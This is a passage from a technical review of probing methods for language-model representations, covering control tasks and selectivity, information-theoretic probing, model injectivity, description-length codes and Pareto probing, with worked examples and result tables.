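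The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the word determines the label and the word can be identified from the vector. If the labels were independent, a probe could not reach 92.8% accuracy on them. This matters little when a researcher is choosing among probes for one representation, since the vectors contain the same information about the control labels for every probe. It matters more when someone compares the selectivity of two representations.

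The experiments support the equivalence only weakly. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT by both criteria. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe the agreement as high because it matched their baselines, but the baseline correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18. Each baseline compared the rankings from a single criterion scored once by accuracy and once by loss.

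### When the representation helps with random labels

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which selectivity and another standard check led to opposite conclusions. They replaced the probe with a prompt. GPT-2 was given a sentence followed by a word from that sentence, and had to output the tag next. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text. They also trained two ordinary probes and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

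| Accuracy in % | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, trained GPT-2 | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Multilayer probe, trained GPT-2 | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Linear probe, trained GPT-2 | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Prompting, random weights | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Multilayer probe, random weights | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear probe, random weights | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

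Prompting learned almost nothing on the random model. Its part-of-speech accuracy was 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.89%. Yet judged by selectivity on the trained model, prompting would be the method most prone to learning the task by itself.

Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks: that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels, so control accuracy measures the probe alone. If that were true, control accuracy would be about the same on any representation. But it fell for all three methods when the researchers switched the model to random weights, and for prompting it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

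Hewitt and Liang's figures also show that control accuracy depends on the representation, but in their case the change goes the other way. They tested an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Their reported accuracies and selectivities imply that a linear probe got 75.7% on the control task with this layer, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first layer. An untrained layer that mixes trained word vectors may leave the words easy to recognize, whereas randomizing all of GPT-2's weights made them harder to recognize.

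Random labels guarantee that the model has not learned the answers, but the model can still make words easy to tell apart, which a probe also needs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) relies on the same point when it notes that deleting the directions a control probe uses erases the ability to distinguish words. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, just as accuracy on the real task does.

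It is less clear that prompting is the better probe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix has trainable parameters and could learn the task, and that they don't know why it does so badly on the random model. They suggest that a prefix may work by steering the model's own computations, and that a random network may have no useful ones to steer. If so, the low score is only weak evidence of how much the prefix learns by itself on a trained model.

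The dependence on word identity also explains why selectivity can be negative for a property that a model represents to some degree. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on 19 snapshots of two Pythia models, taken between the first training step and the last. Two of their tasks were to predict how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the sentence's tree. Selectivity on both tasks was negative at every snapshot in both models. A word's identity is easy to read from its vector, whereas its depth varies from sentence to sentence, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Yet selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training while the control scores hardly changed, so the real properties were becoming easier to predict.

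### Control tasks in recent studies

Researchers still use control tasks to reject results that look good. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained multilayer probes to predict a language model's answers to simple questions, such as the color of an object. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. Six of the results on object color were above 0.82, but Nadaf discarded all six after comparing them with a control task, because the probes had exploited how common each answer was.

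In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for a part-of-speech dataset and applied it to seven language models and six languages, using a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units. The selectivity of each model's best layer ranged from −0.82 for AfriBERTa on Igbo to 43.13 for Nguni-XLMR-large on isiXhosa. They conclude that the models reliably represent grammatical roles in every language except Igbo.

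In this study, comparing models on the same language is safer than comparing languages. AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R-large with further training on African languages, had higher selectivity than the original in all six languages, by 2.0 to 7.0 points. Both models were tested on the same words and the same random labels, so this is good evidence that the extra training made parts of speech easier to predict. AfriBERTa, however, had no isiXhosa in its training data, yet its selectivity on isiXhosa was 30.87, higher than any model's on the other five languages. This may be because isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a test text contains many words the probe has never seen. That would lower the highest possible control accuracy and raise selectivity, regardless of what the model had learned.

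Word-type controls don't suit every task. Aduah and Meyer instead compared trained models with untrained networks for named entities, which can span several words, and for the topic of a news article, which belongs to the whole text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, argues that control tasks don't apply when the training and test words are entirely different, because memorized labels are then useless. Wang and colleagues did compute selectivity under such a split, for probes that predicted how common a word or a sequence of words is. Their control probes did worse than always guessing the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made the selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

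The idea behind control tasks also applies to shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded a language model's internal vectors while it reasoned through a problem step by step. They then inserted each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the vector. Its score was the probability that it ranks a random successful vector above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance level. Over 25 tasks, the score averaged 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

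Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by working out a vector's position in the chain and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label. It is the direct counterpart of a random tag for each word type, and it measures how well a probe can recognize positions and memorize labels for them.
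- The within-position control shuffles the real outcomes among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but nothing else about a vector predicts its label.

| Average over 25 tasks | Real task | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

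The within-position control improves on the original design because it measures how well a probe could score on the real labels using position alone. For LLaMA, that score would have been about 0.55, far below the actual 0.84. The method also exposed a failure on a task about judging causes, where the probe for Qwen scored 0.52 and its selectivity against the origin control was −0.02.

### What a selectivity figure supports

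A selectivity of 26.0 is the difference between the accuracies of two separately trained probes, one for real tags and one for random tags. It doesn't mean that 26.0 points of the real-tag accuracy come from the representation and the other 71.2 from the probe, because nothing shows that the real-tag probe memorized as much as the random-tag probe. Selectivity also doesn't show how high the two accuracies are, since 97 − 71 and 60 − 34 are both 26. A report should therefore give both accuracies.

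High selectivity is evidence that a probe relied on a pattern more general than a list of words and their labels, but it doesn't show which part of the model produced the pattern or whether the pattern is grammatical. There is good reason to be more careful than Barez and colleagues, who write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A linear probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained recurrent layer scored 96.3% on part of speech, with a selectivity of 20.6, although the layer had learned nothing. The probe was probably using patterns already present in the word vectors underneath.

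For the linear probe on ELMo, a researcher can write: "A linear probe labeled 97.2% of held-out words correctly, and 71.2% when we gave each word type a random label, so memorizing arbitrary labels is unlikely to explain its accuracy." The probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so a researcher can say only that memorization could account for most of its accuracy. These scores don't show that the probe memorized the tags or that ELMo does not encode part of speech.

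## How much information a representation contains

"Contains information about the property" has an exact meaning in information theory, which Pimentel and colleagues use to define probing. In this sense, a model's vectors almost always contain information about parts of speech, whatever the model has learned.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about a property before seeing any evidence. For a part-of-speech tag *T*,

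H(*T*) = −Σ p(*t*) log₂ p(*t*),

where p(*t*) is the share of words with tag *t* and the sum runs over all tags. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that half the words in a text are nouns, a quarter are verbs, an eighth are adjectives and an eighth are adverbs. The entropy is then 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find a word's tag, starting with "Is it a noun?" and then "Is it a verb?"

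The conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about *T* that remains after you know the representation *R*. Suppose that each word's vector shows only whether the word is a noun. No uncertainty remains for the nouns, which are half of the words, and 1.5 bits remain for the other half, so the conditional entropy is 0.75 bits.

The mutual information is the difference between the two:

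I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*) = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

The mutual information between the vectors and the tags is zero if they are unrelated, and it equals H(*T*) if the vectors determine every tag. H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who knows the true probability of every tag given every possible vector, so the definition doesn't involve a probe.

### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

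Nobody knows these true probabilities, but a probe approximates them. Its cross-entropy loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct tag, so it loses 1 bit if that probability was a half and 2 bits if it was a quarter. As in Zhu and Rudzicz's formula, the average loss includes a KL term, which is the probe's shortfall compared with the ideal reader:

loss = H(*T* | *R*) + KL.

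The shortfall is never negative, because no set of predictions does better on average than the true probabilities. The loss is therefore at least as large as H(*T* | *R*), which means that

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − loss.

A researcher can calculate the right-hand side. In the invented example, suppose the probe recognizes every noun and, for any other word, gives verb, adjective and adverb a probability of one third each. Its average loss is 0.79 bits, so the estimate is 1.75 − 0.79 = 0.96 bits. The true value is 1 bit, so the estimate is 0.04 bits too low because the probe is imperfect.

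A better probe brings the estimate closer to the true value from below. Pimentel and colleagues therefore always prefer the best-performing probe, however complex. They accept a probe that memorizes words, because an ideal probe would also use everything the vectors reveal about the words.

Strictly, the argument by Pimentel and colleagues supports using the probe with the lowest loss on held-out data, which may be a small one if there are few labeled examples, although they headed it "Bigger Probes are Better" and Belinkov summarizes it as a case for the most complex probe. The loss must be measured on held-out data because a probe that has memorized its training labels can have almost no loss on them, whatever the vectors contain. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks of different depths and widths and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

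The probe with the lowest loss does not always have the highest accuracy. Suppose that two probes each label 95% of words correctly, with 16 possible tags. The first always gives its chosen tag a probability of 95%, and the second 99.99%. Both divide the remaining probability equally among the other tags. The first has a loss of 0.48 bits and the second 0.86, because the second gives the correct tag far too little probability when it is wrong. If the entropy of the tags is 3.61 bits, subtracting each loss gives information estimates of 3.13 and 2.75 bits, although the probes are equally accurate.

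### The vectors contain what the sentence contains

Pimentel and colleagues then proved a result that undermines their own definition of probing. They assume that a model such as BERT never produces the same vector for words in two different sentences, or for two words in the same sentence. There are infinitely many possible vectors for each sentence anyone could write, so an exact match seems extremely unlikely. If the assumption holds, the vectors determine the sentence, and someone with unlimited resources could recover the text from them.

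The other ingredient is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about anything. It applies in both directions:

1. The model computes the vectors from the sentence, so the vectors contain no more information about the tags than the sentence does.
2. Somebody could compute the sentence from the vectors, so the sentence contains no more information about the tags than the vectors do.

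The two amounts are therefore equal, as they are for a sentence in cipher. Anyone who knows the cipher can recover every word, so the enciphered sentence contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original, even if the machine that enciphered it has no grammar.

The absolute claim "BERT's vectors contain information about syntax" is true, but we know that before running any experiment. A similar claim holds for every property that the text reveals, and for any network that gives different sentences different vectors, including one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is therefore "nonsensical".

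The theorem also affects relative claims. If two layers both determine the sentence, H(*T* | *R*) is the same for both, and the difference between a probe's losses on them is

loss₁ − loss₂ = KL₁ − KL₂.

The two layers contain the same information about parts of speech, so a difference in probe accuracy reflects only how much of it the probe failed to extract from each. If a probe does better on layer 6 than on layer 2, it is therefore wrong to say that layer 6 contains more information about parts of speech. The probe extracted more from layer 6, probably because the vectors there are arranged in a way that suits it. This is still a difference between the layers, and often an interesting one, but it concerns how easily a probe can extract the information rather than how much there is.

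### Are the theorem's assumptions true?

The theorem assumes distinct vectors and numbers of unlimited precision. Measuring the true amount of information experimentally also requires a perfect probe.

There is now good evidence that most large language models give different texts different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove this for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next word. For any two different texts, they treat the distance between the model's vectors at the last position as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors.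 They also prove that ordinary training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

They then compared the last vectors of 100,000 texts in several models, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no two that coincided. They also recovered text from the vectors, using an algorithm that tries candidates for the first word piece until one produces the observed vector, then does the same for the second, and so on. On GPT-2 Small it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 pieces each without an error, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position, and the researchers leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

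The proof doesn't cover BERT, which uses context from both directions. In a decoder-only model, the assumption of Pimentel and colleagues is false as stated. The vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it, so "book" has the same vector in "Book a room" and "Book prices rose". No probe can determine from this vector whether the word is a verb or a noun. The theorem still holds for the vectors of the whole sentence taken together, but a single word's vector may contain less information than the sentence does.

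Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers. This limit matters more for some texts than for others. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that, under certain conditions, the last vectors of two different sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Their example is a sequence and a copy of it with the last item repeated once more. When they gave Gemma 7B strings of ones, the difference between the two vectors was almost too small for the computer to store at a length of about 50. The difference shrank more slowly for strings of varied digits.

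Different ordinary texts seem to produce different vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested 100,000 film reviews and web texts on models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families and found no coinciding vectors. It still found none after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number, and only a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding to 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, which does not force nearby vectors together. These tests cover a tiny share of possible texts, but the first two assumptions are still reasonable approximations for probing experiments on normal sentences.

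The third is not, because a real probe has to learn from a limited number of labeled examples and so is never perfect. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the functions in their proofs may be very hard to learn, and their experiments show how much this matters.

### Control functions and gain

Since the total amount of information is known in advance, Pimentel and colleagues measured how much a representation adds to a simpler one. A control function *c* takes the representation and discards part of it. The gain is the information that is lost:

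gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*).

By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. The main control function discards the context. It identifies the word from its BERT vector and replaces that vector with the word's fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence and is built partly from the word's spelling. In practice, the researcher looks up the fastText vector directly and trains a second probe on it.

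They used the multilingual version of BERT and texts in eleven languages. The English texts have 16 part-of-speech tags with an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on fastText left 0.39. The estimates are therefore

- BERT: 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits,
- fastText: 3.61 − 0.39 = 3.22 bits,
- gain: 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy.

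The first two figures are lower limits on the true amounts, apart from sampling error. Their difference is not a limit in either direction, because both probes fall short:

true gain = estimated gain + KL for BERT − KL for fastText.

The estimated gain is too low if the BERT probe has the larger shortfall, and too high if the fastText probe does. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information about a word's part of speech that the sentence adds to the word itself. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this is a fact about English, not about BERT.

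### The results in eleven languages

In the second task in the table, the probe receives the vectors of a word and the word it depends on, and labels the grammatical relation between them, such as subject or object. The first five columns of figures are for part of speech, and percentages are shares of the entropy of the labels.

| Language | Training words | Entropy (bits) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain | Gain on dependency labels |
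|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
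| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

(Some gains differ by 0.01 from the columns beside them because of rounding.)

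BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech tagging in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues infer that most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, so part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a contextual model adds. BERT did better on dependency labels in every language, and the largest gain was 12.2%, in English.

They describe this as at most 12% more information than the baseline, which makes the improvement sound smaller than it was. The 12.2% is a share of the total entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe recovered 3.48 bits, so BERT's extra 0.55 bits is about 16% more than the baseline. It is also 55% of the uncertainty the fastText probe left. Accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

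The six negative gains can't be true values, since discarding the context cannot add information. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, so the BERT probe must have underestimated the information in its representation by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative figures to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

This must be right in general, but the amount of data does not explain which languages were affected. Marathi had the fewest training words and a clearly positive gain, while Finnish had more than 160,000 and a negative one. The fastText vectors may simply have been easier to use in some languages. They were made separately for each language, and in Finnish and Turkish a word's ending often reveals its part of speech, whereas multilingual BERT has to serve about a hundred languages with one set of weights.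 There was also little for context to add. A rough count by Pimentel and colleagues suggests that knowing the word leaves only 0.06 bits of uncertainty in Finnish and 0.08 in Turkish, compared with 0.26 in English. (Such counts come out too low because a word that occurs once in the data looks unambiguous.)

Six of the eleven part-of-speech figures are impossible as estimates of information, but all eleven make sense as comparisons between what two carefully chosen probes achieved.

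### What low accuracy shows

The inequality behind these estimates gives only a lower bound on the information in the vectors. If a probe does no better than guessing from the overall frequencies of the tags, its loss equals H(*T*) and the estimate is zero. The bound is then I(*T*; *R*) ≥ 0, which is true of any representation and any property. A failed probe shows only that the training procedure did not find a successful classifier in this probe family with this data.

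The early claims by Hupkes and colleagues and by Adi and colleagues that information was absent therefore don't follow if "encoded" means that the mutual information is above zero. Adi and colleagues' qualification about usefulness is easier to defend, because they tied it to "how the representation is likely to be used". If later users will also train small classifiers on the vectors, a small classifier's failure is relevant to them. Hupkes and colleagues' main finding also still holds, because they compared how well the same kind of probe predicted two different sequences of numbers.

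Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This follows from their theorem for properties that the text reveals, provided that the probe receives the vectors for the whole text. It doesn't follow for a probe that receives only the vector of "book" at the start of a sentence, because a decoder-only model computes that vector without using the later words that would reveal the property. The information is missing in that case, but we know this from how the model works, not from the probe's score.

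In some well-documented cases, a linear probe does badly even though the representation contains the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reviews research on whether neural networks represent properties as directions in the space of their vectors. It cites a 2021 study by White and colleagues in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

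A linear probe sometimes fails because of how the vectors are arranged. A study in the survey found that a type of recurrent network represents an item's position in a sequence by concentric layers. Köhn's argument about linear probes implies that each label must occupy a single convex region. Any convex region that contains a whole outer layer also covers the layers inside it, so a linear probe must fail here, while a multilayer probe can succeed. Some curved arrangements don't cause this problem. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a linear probe can in principle separate the seven points because a straight line can cut each one off from the rest.

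In other cases, the researcher has chosen the wrong label. One study trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Changing the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99%. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe that uses the direction for "mine" to predict black will be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. The model's vectors still contained the color of each piece, because it can be worked out from whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

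*Representation in large language models* gives negative results more weight. It agrees that one probe's failure is poor evidence, comparing the probe to a child who cannot follow scavenger hunt clues that an adult could. But it argues that the failure of every probe a researcher tries is "strong (though defeasible)" evidence that the information is absent.

But the paper defines information as mutual information. If the text reveals a property, there are strong reasons to expect the mutual information to be above zero before anyone trains a probe, and even many failed probes should barely change that expectation. Repeated failure is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that the vectors do not hold the property in any form that probes of these kinds can learn to read from the available data, as long as the probes are different enough that at least one would probably have succeeded if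 they did. Ten linear probes trained from different starting points are too similar, since they would all have failed on the onion and done poorly on the black and white pieces in Othello.

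## How easily a property can be extracted

A property is easier to extract from a representation when a probe can predict it with less training data or a simpler design. Two layers can contain the same information about parts of speech even if a probe needs a hundred labeled words to find it in one layer and a hundred thousand in the other.

Many researchers say they always wanted to measure how easily a property can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues had proved that BERT's vectors contain as much information as the sentence, and inferred that looking for syntax in them was nonsensical. Hewitt and colleagues accept the proof but infer that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They think a model does useful work when it turns a sentence into vectors from which a simple function can read the parts of speech. Immer and colleagues argue for the same view on the practical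 grounds that people use pretrained representations in the hope of training good systems with fewer labeled examples.

"Easy" has no definite meaning until the researcher states the probe family and the amount of training data. If a representation stores an item's position in a sequence as concentric shells, a multilayer probe can predict the position easily, but a linear probe cannot predict it at all. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show why the amount of data matters. In their example, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of binary digits has an odd or an even sum. They compare two representations, the full string of digits and a single digit that matches the label, for example, 90% of the time. A probe on the single digit reaches 90% accuracy immediately and never improves. A probe on the full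 string does little better than chance until it has seen enough examples to work out the subset, and then it reaches 100%.

Finally, the researcher needs a measure of how difficult the property is to extract, such as the number of examples, the size of the probe's weights or a total in bits. The four methods below make these choices differently.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), treat probing as a problem of sending messages. A sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which it gives high probability takes few bits to encode. But the receiver needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total length must also include the bits needed to convey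 the probe.

The online code pays this cost indirectly. The sender divides the data into *S* blocks and transmits the first without a probe. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode and decode the next block, and train again on the larger set. The length of the whole message is

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p_i*(block *i* + 1),

where *t*₁ is the number of words in the first block and *K* the number of possible labels. The term *p_i*(block *i* + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on blocks 1 to *i* gives to all the correct labels in the next block, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1.

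Suppose there are four possible tags and 1,000 words in three blocks. The table compares two representations, A and B (all figures are invented).

| Block | Words | Words used to train the probe | A: bits per word | A: total bits | B: bits per word | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 0.8 | 240 | 1.5 | 450 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.9 | 540 |
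| All | 1,000 | | | 620 | | 1,190 |

Sending every tag at 2 bits would take 2,000 bits, so A compresses the labels by a factor of 3.2 and B by 1.7. Suppose that a probe trained on all 1,000 words ends with a loss of 0.2 bits per word on either representation. An ordinary probing experiment would find no difference between them, but the code is shorter for A because the probe learns faster from A. Voita and Titov subtract the final loss, 200 bits over all the words, from the total code length and attribute the rest to the probe: 420 bits for A and 990 for B.

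The variational code pays for the probe directly by including its weights in the message. Exact weights would take far too many bits, so the sender transmits a range of plausible values for each one. The length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + average of −log₂ *p_θ*(labels | vectors),

where α is a distribution over weights that both sides agreed on beforehand (the prior), β is the distribution that training arrives at, and the average is over weights θ drawn from β. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds little to the first term. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes units that the probe does not need.

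They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy in %: real tags | Random tags | Online code: real tags | Random tags | Variational code: real tags | Random tags |
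|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies on real and random tags differ by 5.6 points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. The pruned probe for the random tags is also larger, since the variational method kept 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags.

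At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags. Voita and Titov take this to mean that accuracy is wrong and description length is right, but accuracy is not wrong here. Layer 0 ignores context, which only the real tags depend on. The code lengths add that learning the random tags takes more effort. (The paper's text describes these codes as twice as long as those for the real tags, but in its table they are 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.)

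Code length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings and higher on the real tags in the other two, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, while the code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

The measure also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above layer 0, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 in a second dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. They report that the online and variational codes agree, which is true of nearly all their results. An exception is layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There,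 the online code was shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly longer (56,800 against 54,300).

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) questions whether researchers need description length to distinguish trained encoders from random ones. It found that once the test sets were filtered to counter memorization, plain accuracy was significantly higher for trained encoders in almost all cases.

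### What a code length depends on

A code length is the exact number of bits that one procedure needs to send one set of labels, but a reader can't tell whether 96,000 bits is a lot without another figure to compare it with. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) therefore reports a compression score, which is the length of the uniform code (the same number of bits for every label) divided by the description length. This makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare. But the uniform code is a very weak baseline. In Voita and Titov's experiment, even the random tags compressed by a factor of 7 to 17 under the online code.

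*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a selective probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels. The ELMo probes would fail this test because a word's identity helps predict any label that is fixed for each word.

Researchers often choose description length to get results that depend less on the probe's settings. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) gives this reason, and Barez and colleagues also recommend considering description length. But researchers still have to choose the amount of data, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Whitney and colleagues repeated the ELMo comparison with different numbers of labeled words. With 461 words, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, layer 1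 had the shortest, 43% shorter than layer 0's.

Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's held-out loss against the size of its training set. An ordinary probing score is one point on this curve, and description length is the area under it up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two representations cross, which one looks better depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose fixing a target loss and counting the examples needed to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 words and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 did not reach it with all the data. With only 461 words, no layer reaches the target, and reporting that is less misleading than ranking the layers. The researcher still has to choose the target and the probe.

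*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related measure. It subtracts the final model's held-out loss from the online code length, much as Voita and Titov did to find the probe's code length, and estimates how much predictive information training has added to the weights. If each example has its own random label, the result is near zero because there is nothing general to learn. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. The same reasoning applies to probes. In the invented example, the probe had to learn more from B's labels because the property was harder to extract from B. The measure depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples.

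### Accuracy against complexity

Description length adds a measure of the probe's complexity to a measure of its errors, so it requires a choice about how many errors a simpler probe is worth. In the variational code, the prior determines this. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that a researcher can always choose a prior that favors certain probes. They instead keep the two measures separate and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity.

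They measure complexity in several ways. For a linear probe, one measure is the rank of its weight matrix, the number of independent directions in the vectors that the probe can use. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which also depends on the size of the weights. For probes of any design, they shuffle the labels among individual words in the text, retrain the probe and measure its accuracy on the training data. Each occurrence of a word then gets its own arbitrary label, unlike in a control task, so the probe can score well only by memorizing examples.

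A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 10, 20 and 30 and accuracies of 80%, 90% and 88%. The probe with complexity 30 is not on the frontier, because the one with complexity 20 is simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the frontier in one number, though Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise against reporting that number without the frontier itself.

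The experiments covered five languages and used 100 linear probes and 50 probes with up to five hidden layers for each representation and task. The representations included BERT, fastText and "one-hot" vectors, which identify each word type but carry no information about context. With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In English, one-hot vectors gave the highest accuracy with simple probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, gave the highest with complex ones.

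Their explanation is that a very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which a one-hot vector provides directly. There may be another reason. They trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe, but their formula for the nuclear norm covers only the probe's own matrix, so the probes on one-hot vectors may look simpler than they were.

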